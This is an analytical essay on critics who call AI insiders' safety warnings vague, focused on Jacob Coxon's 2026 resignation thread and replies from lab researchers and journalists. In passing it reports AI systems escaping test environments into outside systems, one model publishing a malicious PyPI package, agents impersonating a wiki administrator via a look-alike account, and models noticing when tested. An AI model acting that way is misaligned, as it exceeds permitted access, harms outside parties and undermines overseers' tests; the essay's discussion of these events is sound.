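# Criticism of AI safety warnings from insiders as vague or unsupported

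## The September 2026 warning and the kinds of claim it made

An insider warning is a public statement by a current or former employee that their company is creating a danger. The best-known AI warnings come from people at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a public warning in February 2026. Critics object that such statements seldom name an event, document or decision that an outsider could check. The argument became much louder after 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026), reports that the first post had 169 million views five days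 later, compared with 6 million for Leike's.

### Coxon's work and his seven posts

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage in building a language model. Developers have a neural network repeatedly predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, and after each round an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to make later predictions slightly better. The model gets most of its knowledge and general ability this way, and later stages of training shape how it behaves. Coxon's job was therefore to make the models more capable. Booth (2026) pointed out in the TIME article *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* that many of the prominent researchers who left with public warnings had worked on safety. Coxon was well placed to see how fast capability was growing, but presumably knew less about how either company decides that a model is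 safe enough to release.

Coxon said he had done three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Most of that was at OpenAI, which he joined in 2023 and where he worked on the model GPT-4o, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, which relies on Business Insider for the dates. Accounts of his time at Anthropic conflict. The only first-hand figure is Coxon's own, four months, given in Axios' *Scoop*. That would put his start around May 2026, but paddo cites a Daily Caller report that he joined in July, along with critics who say he stayed six weeks. None of these accounts has him at Anthropic for more than about four months.

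*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced the thread in full. Coxon begins by accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. "Self-improving" refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next systems more capable, so that progress could feed on itself. Coxon then offers an explanation for why people who fear this technology go on building it. He writes that many people at OpenAI have not taken in what is at stake, while those at Anthropic have, but expect every rival to behave worse and conclude that they must get there first. He thinks a private company should not be making that gamble, suggests that a temporary ban on improving models may be necessary,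 and asks researchers at other labs to call for different conditions.

The thread mentions one event by name, the "Hugging Face attack". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), published by the Associated Press, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced over the summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. OpenAI's models accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic's reached several outside organisations during security exercises that were mistakenly connected to the open internet. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. People on every side of the dispute cite these incidents.

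### The replies from Hubinger and Marks

Two Anthropic researchers who were staying at the company publicly backed Coxon within a day. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of this above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence, and was not clearly on track to have one. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Sources differ on Hubinger's job title. Booth calls him head of alignment stress testing, while Axios (*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*), Nolan (2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*) and several others call him the company's alignment-science lead. Both titles describe a senior role working on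 alignment.

Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, wrote at greater length and in a personal capacity. He said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something about as bad, possibly in the next few years, and that more senior employees worry more. He attributed the decision to continue to a mix of commercial incentives and fear of less responsible rivals. He also said that researchers can nudge models towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align them, and that "insofar as there is a plan", it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment work to align their own successors.

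### Four kinds of claim

Much of the later quarrel comes from people answering different sentences of the thread. Four terms help to separate them.

A *forecast* is a claim about what will or may happen, such as a 10% chance of human extinction within ten years. A *belief report* is a claim about what people inside a company think. An *allegation* is a claim that a named company or person did something wrong. A *documented disclosure* is an allegation that comes with records, such as emails, contracts or test results.

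| Post | What Coxon wrote, in brief | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither company "is acting responsibly"; both are racing to superintelligence | Allegation |
| 2 | AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power | Forecast |
| 3 | The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Belief report |
| 3 | Many executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private | Belief report, close to an allegation but without names |
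| 4 | Many at OpenAI have not absorbed the stakes; Anthropic staff trust no one else to act responsibly | Belief report |
| 5 | Entering the race is a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should launch | Moral judgement |
| 6 | American labs could now agree to slow down, but the world is not on track to prevent a global race | Forecast |
| 7 | Lab researchers should think about what they are helping to start | Appeal |

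The last row of the definitions has no counterpart in the table. Coxon published no records.

A forecast can be checked only after the fact, and only if the forecaster has named an outcome and a date. "Soon" is vague. Coxon was slightly more specific in the interview with Booth that The Bhutanese reprinted, saying that loss of control is "the default trajectory in the next couple of years" unless people start to act. Because of that condition, the forecast would not be disproved if governments or companies acted and nothing terrible followed.

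Hubinger gave an outcome, a period and a number, but his estimate is still very hard to test. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 1% and Hubinger puts it at exactly 10%. The sceptic then expects humanity to survive the decade with probability 0.99, and Hubinger with probability 0.90. If it does survive, a reader who began by trusting them equally should favour the sceptic by only about 52 to 48. If it does not, nobody will be left to check the estimate. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes the figure as a personal estimate, not a measurement or a company forecast, and notes that plenty of serious researchers put the risk far lower, some of them at effectively zero. Any earlier test would need forecasts of smaller steps, for instance that AI systems will do a stated share of a lab's research by a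 stated year, and the thread contains none.

"The people building AI earnestly believe" introduces a claim about belief, which outsiders can check by asking those people. A confidential survey of lab staff would confirm the claim if a large share gave extinction a serious probability, and would refute it if only a handful did. The available evidence falls short of such a survey but mostly supports Coxon. Hubinger and Marks agreed with him under their own names. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Nolan adds that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. She also cites a 2022 poll of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave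 a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome.

None of this quite matches what Coxon wrote. People can sign a letter about slowing down for many reasons other than expecting extinction, and the 2022 respondents were researchers in the field at large, not lab staff. People who agree with a viral post are also more likely to reply than colleagues who think it overblown. Coxon wrote of "the end of the decade", roughly four years off, while Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036. Hubinger's number therefore does not confirm Coxon's deadline, though readers have often conflated the two. Marks's "the next few years" is closer, but he gave no probability. The word "could" is also weak, since someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both say that AI could kill everyone.

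The thread also narrows the claim, because if many people at OpenAI, where Coxon spent most of his career, have not absorbed the stakes, then "the people building AI" cannot mean everyone who builds it. He told Booth that OpenAI had many more people who were there just for money or had not really thought about the matter, and that its leakier culture made it harder to tell what its executives really thought. His report is therefore strongest for Anthropic, where staff debated the risks openly.

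A report of what insiders believe, even when confirmed, is evidence only about their beliefs. If every employee of every lab put the chance of extinction at 10%, outsiders would learn something important about those companies, but they would still have to ask whether the employees had good grounds for that estimate.

### The allegation, and what Coxon told interviewers

Readers can test Coxon's claim that "neither company is acting responsibly" only if they know what each company did and what standard it should have met. Coxon names two companies, which is more than many insider warnings do, but he describes their conduct only in general terms and cites no rule, promise or law that either company broke.

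In an interview, Booth asked him what he had seen that made him leave. He cited two conclusions, that things were speeding up and that "they're not under control", rather than a single breakthrough. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and that he did not believe it was cutting corners at present. He told CNN that current AI is not yet a threat to civilisation.

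These answers show that Coxon feared what might happen in the future. He was not reporting something reckless he had watched Anthropic do, though that is the most natural reading of his first post. He told Axios that a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners" or skip steps in the oversight process. His claim about Anthropic's day-to-day safety work is therefore a forecast. He still alleges that taking part in the race is itself irresponsible, however careful the participant. The Next Web also reads him this way, as calling the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it rather than fake.

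That charge has some substance, and some of the facts behind it are public. According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, weeks after the Hugging Face incident, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that Anthropic had withdrawn a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, and The Next Web dates the retreat from a unilateral safety commitment to February. However, Huamani quotes a recent statement by Anthropic that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Coxon left readers to find the withdrawn pledge themselves. If he had built his first post on it, they could have compared the old wording with the new and argued about whether the change was wrong.

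Hubinger's statement about Anthropic was closer to checkable than Coxon's. The claim that the company has no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence concerns one company at one time, and it comes from someone whose job is to know. An official could ask Anthropic for whatever plan it has and have outside experts read it, perhaps starting with the one Marks sketched. In that respect, the statement is much closer than the bare word "responsibly" to being *actionable*, meaning specific enough for an official with legal power to open an inquiry, demand records or order a change.

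### Records, and the word "whistleblower"

A documented disclosure is the easiest of the four to test. Outsiders can check whether the records are genuine, whether they are complete and whether they support the accusation, and a forged email or a missing page can discredit it. The summer's break-outs are the best-documented facts related to the thread, but the companies had made them public themselves. In its first summary, Anthropic said its models appeared to believe that the outside systems were part of the exercise. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, it conceded that this conclusion had been too strong, Gonzales reports. The first summary therefore gave readers a more favourable picture of the models than the later review of the evidence supported.

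Axios called Coxon a whistleblower in its headline. In ordinary use, a whistleblower is someone who reveals non-public information about wrongdoing or danger at an organisation, and laws define the word more narrowly. Coxon fits loosely at best, since he acknowledged, according to Gizmodo, that he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. paddo argues that Hubinger's endorsement, which included a number, turned the resignation into a disclosure. The endorsement made Coxon's account of those leaders' beliefs far more credible, but it added no records. Departing employees may also have legal reasons to hold back, including duties of confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements, in which they promise not to criticise the company.

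## The view that warnings need evidence to be useful

Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic" because Coxon revealed nothing non-public about the practices that worried him. Emily Forlini (2026) quoted that remark in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, a commentary for Fortune published two days after the resignation. Her article is the fullest statement of the view that a warning like Coxon's needs evidence to be useful.

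### The critics' case

Forlini, who reports on AI for a living, calls the danger "an incredibly serious issue", but she objects that Coxon gave the public and regulators little to act on. A friend had asked her in a group chat what she thought of the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it, and Forlini found no answer in Coxon's posts, though he had gone on a media tour and evidently wanted the general public to hear him. She lists what he could have offered: a project to shut down, emails or screenshots showing that leaders ignored warning signs, a new law, the names of executives who should resign, or a detailed account of how Anthropic develops its models and how it could do so better.

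The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz was harsher, accusing Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Vagueposting is internet slang for hinting at something troubling without saying what it is. Lorenz wanted "actual proof and receipts showing specific instances of that negligence", so that someone could correct it and the public would know what he was talking about.

This impatience has a good argument behind it. If a researcher accuses a company of a particular act, the company can deny, explain or correct it, and outsiders can judge the answer. If the researcher accuses it only of irresponsibility, the company can reply that it takes safety seriously, and readers have to decide whose reputation to trust. Coxon had also seen far more of these companies than nearly all his readers had, so it seems reasonable to expect specifics from him.

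The three critics make slightly different claims. Krietzberg described Coxon's statement as "broad ideas-based, not specific company wrongdoing", and someone who finds the thread valuable could agree with that description. Forlini thought the warning was useful but could have been more so. Only Lorenz predicted that it would do damage.

### Five complaints in one word

The charge that Coxon was vague covers five complaints, some much fairer than others: that he disclosed no non-public facts, named no decision or person, supplied no records, did not explain how present conduct leads to disaster, and proposed no remedy.

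Krietzberg is mostly right that the warnings lack non-public facts. When Lorenz accused Coxon of "doomer posting", Coxon told TIME that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane", because anyone could look at what the chief executives had said in public, Gizmodo reports. That is a decent reply to the charge of exaggeration, but it supports Krietzberg's point because it relies on public statements. The interviews contain a few things that only an insider could report. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead, and that models noticing when someone is testing them was now "just a daily fact" of the work. He told WIRED that colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity", according to Gonzales. These remarks convey the mood inside the labs and something of how the models behave, but they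 do not expose a company practice.

The thread also names no decision or person. Coxon wrote that many executives "express fear privately", but since he identified none of them, none has to confirm or deny it. Lorenz's demand for "specific instances of that negligence", however, assumes that Coxon had witnessed some. By his own account he had seen none at Anthropic, so he could hardly give examples from there. The critics' case is strongest on OpenAI, where Coxon worked far longer and which he rated well below Anthropic on responsibility. He presumably had reasons for that rating, but neither Axios nor Gonzales reports a single example from him.

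Coxon could have been more specific without revealing any secrets by picking one public event and explaining what Anthropic should have done differently. By June, The Next Web had compiled a dated timeline of the company's year from public events. In April, a version of its Mythos model escaped from a controlled test environment, and in June, a White House order forced two of its models offline.

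Nobody disputes that he published no records, but it is less clear what records would have proved. Anthropic's assessment of its own models' break-outs, published on 9 September, is a fair example of the detail Forlini wants. Gonzales reports that it covered four incidents. Anthropic found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for other cases as serious and found none. In the incident that concerned the company most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

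The assessment could be very useful to an official because it gives dates, a count of affected systems and a known cause for the four incidents, and each detail suggests a further question for the company. But it does not show that AI could kill everyone by 2030, and no leaked email could either. Records can settle whether a company behaved badly, whereas they can only make a forecast somewhat more or less likely. The lack of records is therefore a fair objection to the allegation in Coxon's first post and to his claim about executives' private fears, which a message or two might have confirmed if he was free to publish them. It is a much weaker objection to his predictions.

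The fourth complaint, that Coxon never explained how the companies' present conduct leads to catastrophe, is about half right. The Next Web thought his argument "more specific than the summary suggests", and a reader who combines the thread with the interviews can reconstruct most of it:

1. Each lab fears that a less careful rival will overtake it.
2. Under that pressure, a lab cuts corners or skips steps in its oversight.
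3. Its models meanwhile become more capable and take over more of the research that produces their successors.
4. Because models can tell when someone is testing them, good test results become weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.
5. Sooner or later, a lab starts training a system that it neither understands nor controls.

For the last step, Coxon asked his fellow researchers whether they wanted to start "a superintelligent RL run without a rigorous understanding of its mind". RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. His warning still leaves out how a system outside human control would go on to kill everyone, and why this might happen by the end of the decade. Gizmodo notes that Coxon spoke admiringly of *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario that tries to fill in such steps. But he may not accept every step in it, and readers cannot tell which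 ones he would defend.

Coxon offered more of a remedy than Forlini's criticism suggests. Forlini writes that he "doesn't suggest any new legislation" and that his main appeal was to other researchers. But his sixth post raised the possibility of "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", a phrase CTech highlighted. Gonzales reports that he also suggested to WIRED that Anthropic and OpenAI could start by agreeing on restrictions related to recursive self-improvement, with international agreements perhaps to follow. He therefore specified who should act first and what they should limit. The ban was also definite enough for Coxon's former chief executive, Dario Amodei, to take a different position. As paddo points out, Amodei published an essay on slowing AI development four days after the thread, in which he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

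Forlini could fairly answer that this does not help her friend, who cannot take part in an agreement between two AI companies. Coxon's proposals offer a policy aim and a first step, but they leave out most of what a working rule would need, such as who enforces the ban, how long it lasts and what counts as an improvement. Labs already use AI in their research, so a limit on recursive self-improvement would have to separate permitted help from forbidden acceleration. Gonzales notes that there is no broad consensus on where to draw such limits.

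### How a vague warning might do harm

Forlini argues that without more information, Coxon is "more likely to create anxiety than change". Lorenz thinks Coxon's generalities will increase public fear and lead to "terrible policy". If both are right, a general warning makes people anxious without telling them what to correct, and frightened politicians then pass bad laws.

The evidence for the first step is weak. Forlini offers her friend's message, her own sense that doomsday posts leave the public unsettled, and the singer Sheryl Crow's urging her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. A post with more than 150 million views probably did worry a lot of people, but the critics need a stronger claim, that a vague warning causes more useless worry than a detailed one. Forlini's own account is evidence against it. She thinks the post spread partly because anxiety about AI had already reached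 record levels after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. That hack was a specific, well-documented event, and it frightened people because it was a "tangible example".

Another Fortune article, Lichtenberg's (2026) *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, contains a better argument for the critics. It applies Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of the availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible the more often they meet it, so they repeat it, which makes it seem more plausible to others, whatever the evidence. If that happened here, many readers came to believe Coxon because so many people were talking about him. Lichtenberg adds that a cascade can spread a true warning just as easily as a false one. The theory gives a good reason not to treat 150 million views as evidence, but it does not show that Coxon's warning was wrong, or that people would have responded more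 sensibly if he had attached documents.

The second step is closer to logic than to an empirical finding, since nobody can correct a negligent act that nobody has named. But within a day of the thread, Evan Hubinger had supplied something more definite by admitting Anthropic's lack of a plan. Forlini also suggests that if Coxon had been more specific, "we might have already seen some" change. She was writing two days after he resigned, which is hardly enough time for a company or a legislature to change course in response to any warning. Three days later, paddo judged that Amodei's public agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". That fits Forlini's prediction, but it was still very early to tell.

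Lorenz does not support the prediction of terrible policy or name any particular policy, at least in the remarks that Forlini quotes. Politicians did react quickly. Lichtenberg reports that within about 48 hours a former Treasury minister in Britain had called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP had proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. The MP's proposal lends Lorenz some support, because a court could not apply the ban until someone defined "out-of-control", and Coxon's thread does not define it. However, the ban is only a proposal, not a law. In the United States, according to paddo, Senator Bernie Sanders was already drafting a bill to pause AI development before Coxon posted, so that idea did not come from the thread. Whether a pause would be terrible policy depends mainly on how dangerous AI is and whether a pause would reduce the danger,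 and Lorenz cannot settle either question by pointing out that Coxon was vague.

Forlini fears that warnings will lead to worry without action, while Lorenz fears they will lead to the wrong kind of action. Both could be right if ordinary readers feel helpless while legislators rush to act, but evidence for one outcome would not be evidence for the other.

### What Forlini concedes

Forlini does not think Coxon should have kept quiet, and she rejects the "absolutist view" that he did more harm than good. She credits him with leaving before his Anthropic shares vested, which protects him from the charge that he was promoting a company whose stock he owned. However, he told Axios that he still holds equity in OpenAI, so this protects him only partly.

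She also concedes that Coxon's lack of detail might make it easier for others to speak, because they "may not want to feel the pressure of bearing the burden of proof". This is a real argument for vague warnings. It is much easier for a researcher to say that a colleague is right than to collect emails as proof first and then risk a dispute with an employer.

Something like this did happen after the thread. Lichtenberg reports that Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", which is easier to say of a broad account than of a detailed accusation. Hubinger and Samuel Marks went further and were more specific than Coxon had been. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom paddo cites, called the episode a preference cascade, meaning that people who had kept a view to themselves voiced it once they saw that others shared it. The thread was not the only cause.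 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published his worries about racing towards self-improving AI two days before Coxon resigned, according to Nolan, and lab employees had signed their open letter in July.

If vague warnings do lead to more specific ones, Forlini's complaint applies less to the first person who speaks than to those who follow. She seems to partly accept this, since she closes by asking people to push researchers to be more specific and does not ask anyone to ignore them until they are.

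### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Journalists had made the same complaint seven months earlier about a much vaguer document, Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter from Anthropic. Sharma joined the company in 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team from the team's formation in early 2025. On 9 February 2026 he posted the letter on X, having shared it with his colleagues, and it included four footnotes and a poem at the end.

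Sharma was much more specific about his own work than about the danger. He had studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, and had helped to develop and deploy defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He had also written one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its purpose. His warning was that "the world is in peril" from many connected crises, of which AI and biological weapons were only two. His only comment about Anthropic was that he had often seen how hard it is to act on one's values, in himself, in wider society and in the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

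Sharma did not explain what those pressures were, who applied them or what anyone had set aside. He named no product, decision or colleague, and he asked for no change at Anthropic or elsewhere. All five complaints therefore apply more strongly to his letter than to Coxon's thread, in which Coxon at least accused two companies of racing towards a particular technology and suggested a way to stop. In Sharma's defence, he wrote the letter for colleagues, some of whom probably knew what he meant, and most of it was about why he wanted a different life. He hoped to study poetry and devote himself to "the practice of courageous speech".

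Reporters treated Sharma's resignation letter as a public warning but found little concrete information in it. CNN called the letter "cryptic" and said it made only vague references to Anthropic. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, found it "painfully devoid of specifics" and said such resignations are often "self-exonerating advertisements" for the person leaving, though he could not see what Sharma stood to gain. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* mocked its "moral clarity through extreme vagueposting" and asked whether Sharma would later reveal what he had seen inside the company. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* quoted an X user, Michal Podlewski, who joked that the AI safety resignation letter was "now a distinct literary genre".

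The letter's vagueness also let readers take it as more damning than it was. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported that, according to Sharma, the safety team constantly faced pressures to set aside what mattered most. Sharma had written "we" in a sentence about the organisation as a whole, and had described the same failing in himself and in society at large. Semafor's version is a complaint that Anthropic was pressuring its safety staff, which Sharma may have meant but did not write.

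Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for Sharma's work, but that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. The correction was useful because headlines such as PC Gamer's had inflated his role. However, in the statement as CNN reported it, the company did not address the pressures he mentioned, and his letter made no specific charge that would have obliged it to respond.

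Zoë Hitzig gave a more specific warning the same week, when she announced in a New York Times essay that she was resigning from OpenAI after two years as a researcher. She cited "deep reservations" about the company's emerging advertising strategy. According to CNN's summary, she argued that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and that this information could now be used to manipulate them. She made clear which decision she opposed and whom she thought it would hurt, so OpenAI could have responded on both points.

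## The view that the warning stands without secret documents

Zoë Hitzig could name what she opposed because it was a single decision, OpenAI's move into advertising. Coxon's complaint was about where a whole industry is heading, and his defenders think such a warning can stand without leaked emails or a named culprit. Some of their arguments are much stronger than others.

### What the builders believe

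One reply to Krietzberg is that Coxon's news was about what people believe rather than what companies do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, agrees, though he considers the extinction scenario an absurd fantasy. He liked the thread because it "cast light on what people at OpenAI and Anthropic are thinking", and he saw Evan Hubinger's reply as corroboration. paddo adds that the company had stayed silent after earlier resignations, whereas this time colleagues replied under their own names and nobody senior said Coxon was wrong. On 13 September Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed.

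Lichtenberg points out that the fears were old. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report on lab workers' worries, whose co-author called their level of concern "difficult to overstate". Readers of that report had to trust a secondhand account. In September 2026, they could read the fears in the words of people who still worked at Anthropic, and Hubinger gave a number.

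Those colleagues matter more to the argument than Coxon does. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, stresses how briefly Coxon had worked at Anthropic. Marcus thinks Coxon's years inside the two labs still put him in a position to describe common thinking there. But Coxon's account of staff who understand the stakes and build anyway was about Anthropic, the lab where he had spent less time, so without Hubinger and Marks it would have been a newcomer's impression.

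Marcus also limits the argument, seeing "less reason to believe" that lab staff have broad expertise outside their technical field. A pretraining researcher can say how fast models are improving and how frightened his colleagues are. But whether a hostile AI system could wipe out humanity depends on much else, including how wars work, and Marcus thinks Coxon has not addressed that. The belief defence therefore answers the critics on Coxon's third post but does not support the accusation in his first post that neither company is acting responsibly.

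### Grounds that are already public

A second defence is that Coxon didn't need to leak anything because the reasons for worry were already public. By the time he resigned, both companies had announced that their models had broken into outside systems. OpenAI was also slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Sam Altman explained that the company had always promised to act if it felt capabilities "were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Four days after the thread, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he had become convinced over the previous few months that developers must slow down so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Altman publicly replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Reece, *Pacing the frontier*,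 2026).

Outsiders had also assessed the companies. Gonzales notes that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, gave Anthropic a C+ overall and OpenAI a C in its summer 2026 safety index. Both got a D+ for existential safety, based on evidence from before the summer's break-outs. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* (2026) makes the best use of such outside evidence. It sets aside extinction dates, which nobody can test soon, and looks at whether labs have containment plans. Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that studies frontier safety practices, had found that few of the top labs had published a plan for shutting down a model that resists human control.

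That finding covers only what labs have published, and a lab may have a plan it keeps private. It also concerns a different gap from the one Hubinger admitted. A containment plan covers what to do when a model misbehaves, while a solution to alignment would make the model pursue the right aims, and a company could have a good version of either without the other.

A more awkward weakness of the public record is that the companies write most of it. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's concession that, although Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, reports that OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on tasks. They edited under the name of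 one of its administrators, in one case through an account that swapped a Latin "e" for a near-identical Cyrillic letter. The incident became public only in early September, though OpenAI seems to have known of it for many months. Anyone at OpenAI who knew could have told the public something specific and new. There is no sign that Coxon knew, but the episode undercuts the idea that everything worth disclosing is already public.

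Another problem for Coxon's defenders is that if the grounds for his warning are public, readers can weigh them without him. His contribution is then an expert's judgement of how they fit together, but his thread contains very little of that judgement and cites no risk report, safety index or containment plan. Other people had to assemble the well-supported version of his warning.

The companies' reassurances are often no more specific. Anthropic's statement to CBS about the resignation claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and paddo calls the statement boilerplate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job but barely argues for it. It is fair to expect a journalist who asks Coxon for evidence to ask Amodei for it too, although a lack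 of evidence from Amodei would not excuse a lack of it from Coxon.

### A race with no culprit

Lorenz asked for specific instances of negligence. One reply is that there may be none, because the danger comes from competition between companies that each act defensibly.

Suppose two labs would each like to spend six more months testing their next models, provided the other does the same. Each can win customers by releasing early if the other waits, and will lose customers by waiting if the other releases early. Both therefore do better by releasing early whatever the other does, and they end up testing less than either wanted. This can happen without either lab breaking a rule, so even a full search of both companies' emails might turn up no violation.

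Coxon's fear that even Anthropic could come under pressure to accept greater risks fits this pattern. In his essay, Amodei also warns of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Karpf (2026), who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, is hostile to the essay but agrees with this warning. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he responds to it with "Yes, absolutely" and calls the present race "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He does not conclude that the companies in the race should regulate themselves, and he notes that Amodei's company is currently winning.

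Some evidence suggests that rivals punish restraint. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude models and labelled the company a supply chain risk, in a dispute over limits that Anthropic wanted for safety reasons. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed a wide range of military uses. The episode concerned who may use a model and for what, so it is only indirect evidence about whether labs skimp on testing.

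Companies can also resist the pressure. OpenAI slowed Astra in August, while Anthropic was saying that its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. But after holding back a release, OpenAI began training a stronger model before the end of the month, so it is hard to say how much the race itself slowed.

The argument explains why Coxon might have nobody to accuse, but not why he gave no examples of the race affecting a company. Competition influences observable decisions, such as shortening an evaluation or bringing a launch forward after a rival's announcement. A former employee could describe such a decision without accusing anyone, because it need not be misconduct. Coxon's answer for Anthropic is that the corner-cutting lies in the future, but he has given no such answer for OpenAI.

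### What Coxon gave up, and what it shows

Defenders also say that Coxon gave something up to speak, which is a reason to believe he meant it. Economists call an act a costly signal when it is expensive enough to put off most people who would only be pretending. How strongly such an act suggests sincerity depends on how much more likely sincere people are to do it, not just on how expensive it is. If one in five researchers who truly feared their employer's work would quit before their shares arrived, compared with one in fifty who merely wanted attention, an early resignation would multiply the odds that a researcher is sincere by ten. If attention-seekers would quit early just as often, because it makes a better story, the resignation would be no evidence of sincerity.

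When Coxon left Anthropic, he gave up the chance to receive shares but owned none, a distinction that press accounts have muddled. Anthropic staff must stay for six months before any of their stock vests, meaning that it becomes theirs. By his own account, Coxon left after four months, two months before he could have received shares. If he joined in July, as the Daily Caller reported, he was about four months away. Axios' headline, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, wrongly suggests that he handed back shares he owned. Gizmodo correctly reports that he does not stand to profit from a higher Anthropic valuation because he was not there long enough.

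Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI. NDTV told its readers that most people who raise alarms about an employer wait until their money is safe, and that "Coxon didn't". That is true only of his Anthropic money. He made a narrower claim to Axios, that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Axios gives no value for either holding, so readers cannot tell whether he gave up more than he kept. His OpenAI shares could gain if his warning makes AI look powerful and that appeals to investors, or lose most of their value if it leads to a ban.

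Coxon's larger sacrifice may be his career. According to The Next Web, he said he was leaving the industry altogether, which would mean giving up years of pay in a field where his skills are scarce. That is a stated intention, though, and how much pay he gives up will depend on how long he keeps to it.

Overall, there is good evidence that Coxon is sincere. Even the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who regards the resignation as part of an orchestrated media campaign, calls Coxon's fear "heartfelt" in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). People can plan publicity for things they believe. The evidence of orchestration, as paddo describes it, is that the Wall Street Journal published an interview 18 minutes before the thread and that three AI-policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo calls this an ordinary press embargo.

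However, giving up unvested shares shows how strongly someone holds a belief, not whether it is true, and people have given up far more for false beliefs. Goertzel's other claim weakens the resignation as evidence even more. He says Coxon already held these views, and belonged to a network of people who shared them, before he joined either lab. If so, the resignation reflects a long-standing conviction, and readers cannot assume it came from something he saw at work. He may still have seen things that strengthened it, such as models that can detect when they are being tested.

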